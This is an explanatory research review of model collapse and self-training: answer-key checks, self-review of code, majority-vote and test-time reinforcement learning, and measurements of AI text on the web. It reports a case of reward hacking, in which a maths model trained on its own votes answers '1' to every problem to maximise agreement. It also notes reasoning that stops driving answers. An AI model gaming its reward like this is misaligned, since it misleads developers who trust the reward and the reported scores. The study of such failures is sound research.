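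### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Comparing a solution with an answer key checks only the final answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of multiple-choice questions with four options, and otherwise picks the right option a quarter of the time. Out of 100 chains of thought, 55 pass the check, and 15 of those (27%) are flawed. On harder questions, where the model reasons soundly only 5% of the time, 83% of the chains that pass are flawed.

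Questions that ask for a number are safer. If flawed reasoning produces the right number only 2% of the time, it accounts for 3% of the solutions that pass the check on easier questions and 28% on harder ones. In both formats, the flawed share is highest on the hardest questions.

Training on such chains can produce a model whose answers don't depend on its written steps, as happened with the tiny transformers of Wang, Alazali and Zhong. If something similar happened in a large model, its answers could stay accurate, and a developer who tested only the answers would not notice that the reasoning had stopped contributing to them.

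STaR-type training can help a model answer more questions correctly even if some of the reasoning chains in the data are flawed. These gains aren't evidence that the model's reasoning improved equally, since the accuracy figures for Gemma count only final answers. To keep flawed chains out, a developer needs a verifier that also checks the steps, such as a step grader or, for formal proofs, a proof assistant.

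### Selection that loses the tail

Filtering can damage a dataset even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a program checks statements against a small reference book, and approves 90% of true statements about famous novelists but only 10% of those about obscure ones. If obscure novelists account for 10% of the statements before the check, they account for 1.2% afterwards.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied this problem for organisations such as hospitals and banks, which often can't share their records. A hospital that generates artificial patient records may have only its own patients' records to check them against, so it may reject realistic records of conditions it rarely sees.

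In one model, each generation fits a bell curve to all the data so far, generates new data, and keeps only the samples closest to a target. The curve's spread goes to zero and its mean moves to the target, even though the original data stay in the pool. Accumulating data without this selection would have preserved some of the spread.

Filtering reduces variance more slowly when the kept output is added to earlier data than when it replaces that data. If each generation keeps only the half of its output closest to the mean, and that half replaces the earlier data, the variance falls to about 14% of its original value after one generation. If the kept output is instead added in equal batches to a pool that keeps everything, the same loss takes about ten generations, and 2% of the variance is left after 100. The real data are still in the pool by then, but they make up less than 1% of it.

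Qiao and colleagues propose that several organisations compute a common reference without exchanging their records. Doing so reduced the loss of variety in their experiments. This helps when the narrowness is accidental, but would not when developers select for what people like. According to theoretical work by Ferbach and colleagues, summarised by Yi and colleagues, repeatedly selecting outputs by reward drives a model towards those with the highest reward, and variety collapses.

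### Code models that review their own training data

If the verifier is the model itself, it changes along with the generator. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared this arrangement with fixed outside checks. In each of five rounds, a code model wrote programs from a fixed set of prompts, a review policy selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection for 3,000 steps. They tried five policies:

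- no review
- a compile check, which accepts any program that Python can compile
- a quality rule, which rejects short or repetitive programs
- self-review by probability, which keeps the quarter of 20,000 programs that the model finds most probable
- self-review by verdict, which keeps the quarter for which the model most strongly prefers the word "good" to "bad"

The table gives the percentage of programs that passed the tests in the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ benchmarks, before training and after the fifth round. For outside checks and for self-review, it shows the policy with the higher HumanEval+ score.

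| Model | Before | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

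All four models ended with scores far below where they started, under every review policy. Song, Cai and Zhao conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but their results don't favour the outside checks they tried. Self-review gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three models, and on MBPP+ two models did best with no review.

Their theoretical argument is sound but narrow. If a model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, its review doesn't favor any outputs over others, and training proceeds as if there were no review. Filtering then multiplies the odds by 1. They say that self-review by verdict reached this state, with scores that rose as the programs got worse. The acceptance rate can't confirm this, because the policy always keeps exactly a quarter of the programs. But for the final Qwen model, 32.0% of the programs that passed self-review ran successfully,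 compared with 33.4% without review and 89.8% with the compile check, so by this measure self-review selected programs no better than chance.

It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from repeating the training. With the compile check, Qwen's MBPP+ score fell from 58.2% to 4.5% in the first round, then rose to 12.7% by the fifth. Such a large loss after one round suggests that the fine-tuning itself caused much of the decline. Running the same fine-tuning on human-written programs would show how much. In a further test, adding 5% fresh, verified data did not help, but that result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

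The compile check is weak because a program can compile and still compute the wrong thing. When Amin and colleagues kept only programs that passed unit tests, Gemma's score on MBPP rose from 27.4% to 32.0% over five rounds. The two studies also used different models and fine-tuning, so a direct test of the check's effect would be to add unit tests to Song, Cai and Zhao's loop.

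## Can a model train itself on its own majority answers?

Unit tests and answer keys bring in information from outside the model. Where nobody has the answers, developers can let the model's own votes stand in for them. Training with a *majority-vote reward* has five steps:

1. The model samples many chains of thought for one question, typically 16 to 64.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most frequent one.
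3. Every chain that ends in that answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the chains with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable.
5. The updated model samples chains for the next questions, and the program counts again.

If a share f of the samples agree with the majority, the average reward is f. Each agreeing sample's reward is then 1 − f above the average, and every other sample's reward is f below it. When all the samples agree, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing more from the question.

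### Sharpening

Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of the leading answer and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A leading answer with probability p moves to 2p/(1 + p), so one that starts at 45% rises to 62%, 77% and 87% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong. The table follows the right answer to each of two questions. It leads with 45% on question A, but on question B it has 35% and trails a wrong answer with 45%.

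| Round | Right answer to A | Right answer to B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| 1 | 62% | 24% | 43% |
| 2 | 77% | 15% | 46% |
| 3 | 87% | 8% | 48% |
| In the end | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Average accuracy rises in every round, but the model stops giving an answer it used to give a third of the time. By the end, a single sample is as accurate as a vote among many samples was at the start. Voting makes some models less accurate, so the training can also lower accuracy.

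Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change *sharpening* and propose that it is how self-improvement works. In their account, the model serves as its own verifier, and training moves probability towards the outputs the model already rates highest, so that one sample gives a result that used to take many samples.

The table treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on one question therefore changes the answers to others, which can help or do harm.

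### The answer was always 1

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. They call the method *self-rewarded training*. At each step the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. They ran the method on three collections of problems and tested the resulting models on three sets of contest questions outside the training data.

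Self-rewarded training matched the best scores of training with the true answers on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection and 919 older problems from AIME, an American school contest. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, it also started well, but accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final score with true answers, and then collapsed. With true answers, accuracy kept rising slowly. At its peak, self-rewarded training had roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three collections.

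After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model responded to every problem with a few incoherent tokens and the final answer 1. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1. (The right answer is 8.)

The model's reward jumped just as its accuracy collapsed. A model that always answers 1 agrees with itself completely, so it gets the same maximum reward as a model that is always right. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

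The model can learn to give the same answer to every question because all the questions share its weights. Sharpening each question separately would strengthen a different answer each time. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that, with a constant supply of new, hard problems, giving one answer to everything is easier to learn than solving them. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also failed on DAPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed on MATH when trained for more than two passes through the problems.

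### A faulty reward, not a lost sample

Shafayat and colleagues call this failure model collapse, but it has a different cause from the loss in the bell-curve and rare-fact examples. Chance alone causes that loss, and larger samples slow it.

With a majority-vote reward, the leading answer gains on average in every round. Larger samples make this more certain by reducing the chance that another answer wins the vote by luck. Even a common losing answer, such as one with a 35% share, disappears because training penalises it. The nearest equivalent in research on successive generations of models is low-temperature sampling, which also favours typical output regardless of dataset size.

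The remedies also differ. Keeping real text in the training data preserves rare items, but adding real questions without answers would not correct the reward. In the experiment, training failed soonest on the largest of the three collections.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to keep the early gains:

- They held out 1% of the DAPO problems with their true answers, about 170 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step.
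- They took all the votes in advance from the original model, so that the labels could not change during training. This kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by true accuracy or by how many samples agreed. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes and reached about the level of training on all of DAPO with true answers.

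The third method may only postpone the failure. On the easy problems, the average reward soon reached about 0.9, which left the model little to learn from, and the researchers say the model could still collapse with longer training.

### Training on the test questions

In *test-time reinforcement learning*, the model trains on the questions it is about to answer, without seeing the answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method at about the same time as the work on self-rewarded training. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were right before and after this training. MATH-500 and AMC are further sets of competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

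| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the largest gain there is about eight questions. Taking a majority vote would have produced some of the improvement without any training. When Shafayat and colleagues compared majority votes before and after test-time training, they found a noticeable but limited gain.

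Sharpening the answers to each question separately does not explain all of the improvement, however. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers were correct on only 66.4% of MATH-500, yet its single answers after training were more accurate than that. Zuo and colleagues also found that training on one set of questions improved results on other sets. The model must have learned something from some questions that helped it answer others.

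The model may have partly learned how to present an answer. When Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with true answers, the share of its responses with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. Training with a majority-vote reward can have the same effect, since a response without a readable answer gets no reward. Qwen models are also known to improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, so large gains on them are weak evidence that the model learned mathematics from the votes.

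Test-time training did not collapse into a single answer for every question. Shafayat and colleagues think this is because the test sets are small, so the model's sampled answers to each question soon agree and the updates stop. Experiments on a few hundred questions can't support Zuo and colleagues' conclusion that their method enables "unbounded lifelong learning", and the failure on DAPO is evidence against it.

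### Gains that hide losses

Average accuracy can stay stable while accuracy on some questions falls, as it did on question B. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked three models' accuracy on individual problems. Overall, the models already solved 44.5% of the problems reliably. They learned to solve 0.7% that they could not solve before, and their accuracy fell on 21.6%.

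The losses depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of the problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 13.8%, and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%. Training on majority answers does little harm to a model whose majority answers are mostly correct at the start.

Lin and colleagues stress that the problems a model got worse at outnumber those it learned by 31 to 1. That ratio counts problems rather than points of accuracy, and "learned" excludes problems that the model used to solve occasionally and now solves reliably. The Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though it got worse at more than half of the problems.

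On problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Once a wrong answer had become the majority, the correct answer rarely won again. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the *extinction window*.

### When wrong votes cancel out

Despite these losses, majority voting often comes surprisingly close to training with true answers. Wilson and colleagues calculated that, in four comparisons, self-rewarded training had achieved 55% to 100% of the gain from true answers. They attribute this to the way a training step adds up the adjustments from many questions and applies the total to the shared weights. In batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

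Suppose a batch has B questions, and the true answers would push the weights a distance of 1 per question in a common direction. On a share ε of the questions the vote is wrong, and each wrong vote adds an error of size s. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of their number:

error/signal = s√(εB)/B = s√(ε/B)

If the errors all point the same way, the ratio of error to signal is sε, regardless of batch size. With s = 5 and 30% wrong votes, that is 150%. Unrelated errors at the same settings amount to 68% of the signal in a batch of 16 questions and 17% in a batch of 256.

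Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing the weight updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses. They compared the updates' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between the majority-vote update and the true-answer update was 1 within the margin of error for all five models (three Qwen and two Llama). For one Qwen model, they also corrupted 20% of the true labels. Random corruption left the cosine at 1. When they chose the labels by a common rule, which favoured short wrong responses over long correct ones, the cosine fell to 0.29.

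They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on fresh problems, once using majority answers and once using true answers, and tested both versions on MATH-500 after 20 steps. The accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority answers and by 26.2 points with true answers. The accuracy of a majority vote among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority answers, but to 84.5% with true answers. Training on majority answers thus achieved about 90% of the single-answer gain from true answers but only about a quarter of the gain in voting accuracy, as one would expect if it mainly sharpens the model.

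Training did correct some wrong majorities. Of 66 hard test problems on which the original model's majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would change. The model did not vote on these problems during training, except perhaps on a few near-duplicates, so the corrections came from training on other questions.

This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that wrong majorities rarely recover, but the training differed. Test-time training repeats a small set of questions many times, up to 80 passes for AIME 2024 in Zuo and colleagues' experiments, whereas the run with Qwen3-4B-Base covered at most 6,656 of about 29,000 problems. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when training returns to the same questions. They also trained only a Qwen model, while the heaviest losses occurred in a Llama model.

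The failure on DAPO is harder to reconcile with their account, because it occurred on a large and varied collection. Their run may have been too short to show such a failure. It ended after 26 steps of 256 questions, or about 6,700 questions, whereas the DAPO run had covered 6,400 to 9,600 when it peaked. This comparison is rough because the models and batch sizes differed. But the randomness of their model's output rose sharply after step 15, and Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar rise when their own model failed. Answering 1 to every question is also a clear case of errors with a common direction.

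The two groups also disagree about fixed labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that votes from the original model worked about as well as votes from the current model. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, the original model's votes provided only 63% of the useful part of the update that true answers would give, compared with 98% for the current model's votes. Both findings can be right, because a smaller update in a good direction mainly slows training, and fixed labels can't drift towards a constant answer.

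### How early the winner is fixed

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied which answer wins when two answers are almost tied at the start of training. They used multiple-choice questions with ten options, which a model answers with a single letter, and in their main experiments they trained on one question at a time. They counted a question as decided when one letter reached 95%. They continued training on some sets of questions, and none of the 1,792 decided questions in those sets later changed its winner.

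Chance in the first few votes can decide the outcome. If every answer had its own independent score, the probability that the runner-up wins would be approximately

P(Z > g/s), where g = ln(p₁/p₂)

Here Z is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, p₁ and p₂ are the starting probabilities of the two leading answers, and s is the accumulated noise of the votes, which grows with the square root of the step size. For the question about the author of *The Ferry at Low Water*, Durham starts at 38% and Leeds at 33%, so g is 0.14. If s is 0.28, Leeds wins 31% of the time. With steps a quarter as large, s falls to 0.14 and Leeds wins 16% of the time. Smaller steps therefore make the model's initial preference more likely to win, which helps only if that preference is right.

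The simple formula predicted real training poorly, because shared weights let changes in the other eight options affect the two leaders. A simulation that included these effects, completed before training, predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. When the model trained on up to 64 questions together, the questions also affected one another. In sets of 64, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with a predicted 83% without shared weights.

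This fits the view of Wilson and colleagues that a model's answers to a question shift with the rest of its batch, but it is not evidence that the batch shifts them towards the correct answer. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and wrote no reasoning, so the results may not apply to long chains of thought, where many different chains lead to the same answer.

### Detecting a wrong majority

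Lin and colleagues use the *flip rate*, the share of recent steps in which a question's majority answer changed. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In their experiments, the flip rate rose early in training and then fell before accuracy dropped, so a developer could intervene between the two declines. Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while the majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips questions that were once contested but have since settled. Compared with ordinary test-time training, it raised average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. A rival method did slightly better than TTRL-Guard on the Llama model.

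Other proposals consider how strongly the answers agree. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only under strict conditions and also marks some answers as wrong. *Hi-TTRL* (2026) takes a preliminary vote, then adds hints to the remaining samples to bring the answers together if agreement is too weak or spread them out if it is too strong. *CoRE* (2026) and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticize the vote because it uses only the most frequent answer and discards any information in the others.

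All of these signals come from the model's own samples, so they can show that a majority answer is unstable but not that it is false. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) notes that there is still no formal framework for when such labels are reliable. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn more generally in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

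*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool, which can overturn a popular but false answer. This is most practical where a program can do the checking, as in arithmetic. An outside check can also catch an error that nearly every sample shares from the first step, in which case the flip rate stays near zero.

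## Are today's models collapsing?

In the experiments so far, researchers decided exactly what each model trained on. To show that commercial models are already collapsing, someone would need evidence that the web is filling with AI text, that new models train on that text, and that it makes them worse. Researchers have measured the AI text on the web fairly well, but have much less evidence for the other two claims.

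### AI text on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the largest measurement, estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. A simple random sample would have contained few pages from the most prominent sites, so they grouped sites by how many important sites link to them, sampled each group separately, and weighted the results to match the whole archive.

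To decide whether a page contains AI text, researchers use a *detector*, a program that looks for patterns typical of language models. Suppose it flags a share q of all pages, catches a share s of the AI pages, and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones. If θ is the true share of AI pages, then q = sθ + f(1 − θ), so

θ = (q − f)/(s − f)

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model based on the same idea. They estimated f from pages archived before 2022, where nearly every flag must have been a false alarm. Their main detector, Open Pangram, was set to flag 1% of human-written test texts, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English pages. On old pages that mixed English with another language, it flagged 28.5%.

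Estimating s is harder because nobody knows which web pages a model wrote. On labelled test texts, the detector caught about 73% of AI writing in English and 36% in other languages. Including tests that overlap with the detector's training data would have raised the English figure to 90%. If a detector flags 25% of pages and f is 4.5%, the estimated share of AI pages is 30% when s is 73%, but 24% when s is 90%.

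The reported range of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore looks too narrow. A second detector, Binoculars, adds little reassurance because it was hardly better than chance at telling AI pages from human ones in the fitted model.

Two other studies sampled different parts of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages by the date the Internet Archive first saved them, so its figure covers only new pages.

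| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text | Corrected for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, new and old, August 2026 | 24% | yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, new and old, July 2026 | 10% | no |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, new, by mid-2025 | 35% | no |

New pages naturally contain more AI text than the web as a whole. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center also found signs of AI writing on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. However, Pew explains that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and that those pages are not a random sample.

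The gap between 10% and 24% is more puzzling, especially as Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 33%. Both groups used Open Pangram. Part of the gap may come from short pages, because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with too little text, which make up about 42% of Common Crawl. If every page that Pew flagged was long enough to count, leaving out the short ones would raise Pew's 10% to about 17%. Correcting for missed pages and false alarms, with s at 73%, would then raise it to about 22%. The two groups also used different thresholds and extracted the text differently, which may explain the rest. For now, the share for English pages could plausibly be anywhere between a tenth and a third.

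All three studies depend on detectors from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, so they do not confirm one another independently. Pangram gave Dolezal and colleagues a grant to use its commercial detector, and gave Visokay and colleagues research credits. Both groups say the company had no influence on their research. The Templeton World Charity Foundation and American public research agencies also supported Visokay and colleagues.

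AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, but on 11.6% of pages from the most prominent ones. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on American university and government sites (.edu and .gov).

### From the web into training data

Developers pretrain many of the most widely used models on filtered text from Common Crawl, so some AI-generated text almost certainly reaches those models, but it is unclear how much. Aaron Snoswell, of the GenAI Lab at Queensland University of Technology, cites an industry insider who said that companies sometimes discard as much as 90% of the data they collect.

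Such a filter can raise or lower the share of AI text, depending on which pages it keeps. Suppose 24% of the collected pages contain AI text. If the filter keeps those pages half as often as human ones, they make up 14% of the pages in the training data. If it keeps them twice as often because of their fluent style, they make up 39%. AI text is also about twice as common on long pages as on short ones, so its share of all words is probably higher than its share of pages.

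These figures include pages that a person wrote and a model edited. Such pages may still add facts that no earlier model was trained on, whereas the chains of models that collapsed in experiments received no new information from people.

Developers also generate training data on purpose, especially for fine-tuning, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to have little effect on these later stages of training, because they mostly use newly generated data or data from software environments. Developers check some of this data before training on it, as they did for DeepSeekMath-V2. Training on checked data is closer to the filtered self-training that improved Gemma than to the unfiltered chain in the *Nature* study.

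### Can developers filter out AI text?

Suppose 328 out of 1,000 English-only pages contain AI text, as Visokay and colleagues estimate. A page-by-page filter with Open Pangram's error rates would remove about 238 of them and miss 90. It would also remove about 30 human-written pages. The share of pages containing AI text would fall from 33% to 12%.

A filter like this can also damage the tail. At the false-alarm rate measured on old bilingual pages, it would discard more than a quarter of the human writing on such pages. Some of that writing may contain facts that appear nowhere else. False alarms also cluster within sites, probably because the detector reacts to a site's template, so a filter could remove most of a small site.

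Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole collection of text instead, so that errors on single documents partly average out. Their tool takes three measurements:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly the frequencies of word sequences fall off towards the rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is (they tend to disagree less about AI text)

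It then compares the results with text known to predate the spread of AI writing. If f is now the list of three measurements, μ their average in the older text, and Σ a matrix that records how they vary together there, the score is

score = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

This is a distance measured in units of ordinary variation, so a difference counts for more if human texts rarely show it. The developer chooses a threshold that should flag, say, 5% of clean collections. A simple way of setting the threshold produced four times the intended rate of false alarms. A better method brought the rate close to the target, even for naturally repetitive material such as legal text and computer code.

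The tests were small, and their synthetic text came from small models or handwritten templates. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on contaminated text, its accuracy did not fall, so they could not test whether cleaning the data would help. They also warn that removing more text than is synthetic can do harm.

### The case that collapse has begun

The leading models have improved a great deal since May 2025, when a columnist quoted by Slashdot wrote that collapse was probably already happening and that it would end with answers too bad for any executive to ignore. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

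This is strong evidence against a general decline, but it does not show that AI text did no harm, because developers changed many other things between these models. Testing that would require training the same model twice, once with the AI text and once without it.

*Model Collapse Is Already Happening, We Just Pretend It Isn't*, a March 2026 essay on the blog of the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes "a slow erosion of variance", as quoted by Mind Matters. According to the essay, a model's text still reads well but becomes more generic and carries less information per sentence. The essay compares the process to photocopying a photocopy, where the first few copies look almost the same as the original.

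Rising benchmark scores don't rule out the loss of rare facts, because a model can lose many of them with only a small drop in average accuracy, and progress elsewhere could easily hide that drop. Tests of obscure knowledge are more informative. The best net score on one of them, *AA-Omniscience*, has risen sharply, which gives no sign that the best models are forgetting. But models can also raise that score by declining more questions, and even hard tests mainly cover facts that their makers could look up.

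The usual reply is that laboratory conditions don't match practice. Snoswell thinks catastrophic collapse may be overstated, because most studies test replacing real data with generated data. In *The Collapse of GPT*, published in Communications of the ACM, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo likewise points out that generated text is mixed with human text rather than replacing it. The accumulation theorem supports them by showing that error stays bounded when the real data remain in the pool.

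That reply works well against the columnist's prediction of a runaway decline but less well against the essay, because keeping human text does not remove an error that every model makes in the same direction. If each model's output is off by b, and 35% of every new batch is synthetic, the earlier formula gives a lasting shift of 0.54b. Nobody knows how large b is for commercial models, or how much of it their developers correct in later training.

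### Have models lost variety?

AI pages resemble one another more than human pages do. Dolezal and colleagues turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar pairs of pages were, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The average was 0.070 for pages with AI text, about a third higher than the 0.053 for the others. Both values are close to zero, so two random pages of either kind have little in common. Subject matter may explain some of the difference, because AI text is most common on commercial sites, and pages that sell things may be alike whoever writes them.

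The same study found that pages were more similar in meaning in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47), although any two quantities that both rise over three years will be correlated. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and how far a program could compress the pages, a rough measure of redundancy. This is some evidence against the essay's claim about information per sentence, at least for the web as a whole. They also found no significant link with factual errors, which 50 people checked by looking up claims from the pages. With fewer than 36 monthly samples, they could have missed a small effect.

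None of these comparisons shows that training on AI text caused the sameness, and its timing suggests another cause. Bestvater and colleagues counted words that models favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. These words rose from 12 per 10,000 in the first half of 2023 to 21 in the second half, and have stayed between about 24 and 28 since. The models people used in 2023 had learned mostly from a web with hardly any AI text, so copying earlier models' output from the web can't be the main source of their habits.

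*Preference tuning*, the reinforcement learning that rewards answers people like, is a more likely source. Pages with AI text scored about twice as high for positive tone as other pages, and Dolezal and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to flatter and be too optimistic. There is no reason to expect random copying errors to favour cheerful writing. But a tendency that begins in preference tuning can spread through the web into later models' pretraining data, so the two causes may reinforce each other.

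Kim and colleagues found that different models also share many wrong answers. Training on one another's output could cause this, but so could training on the same human text.

Communications of the ACM reports that Diyi Yang, who studies language processing at Stanford, knew of very little research on how collapse affects diversity. A useful test would compare successive models from the same developer after pretraining but before preference tuning, sampling answers at random from their full probability distributions. If AI text on the web is narrowing the models, the later models' answers should already be less varied at that stage. If only the finished chatbots have become more alike, preference tuning is the more likely cause.
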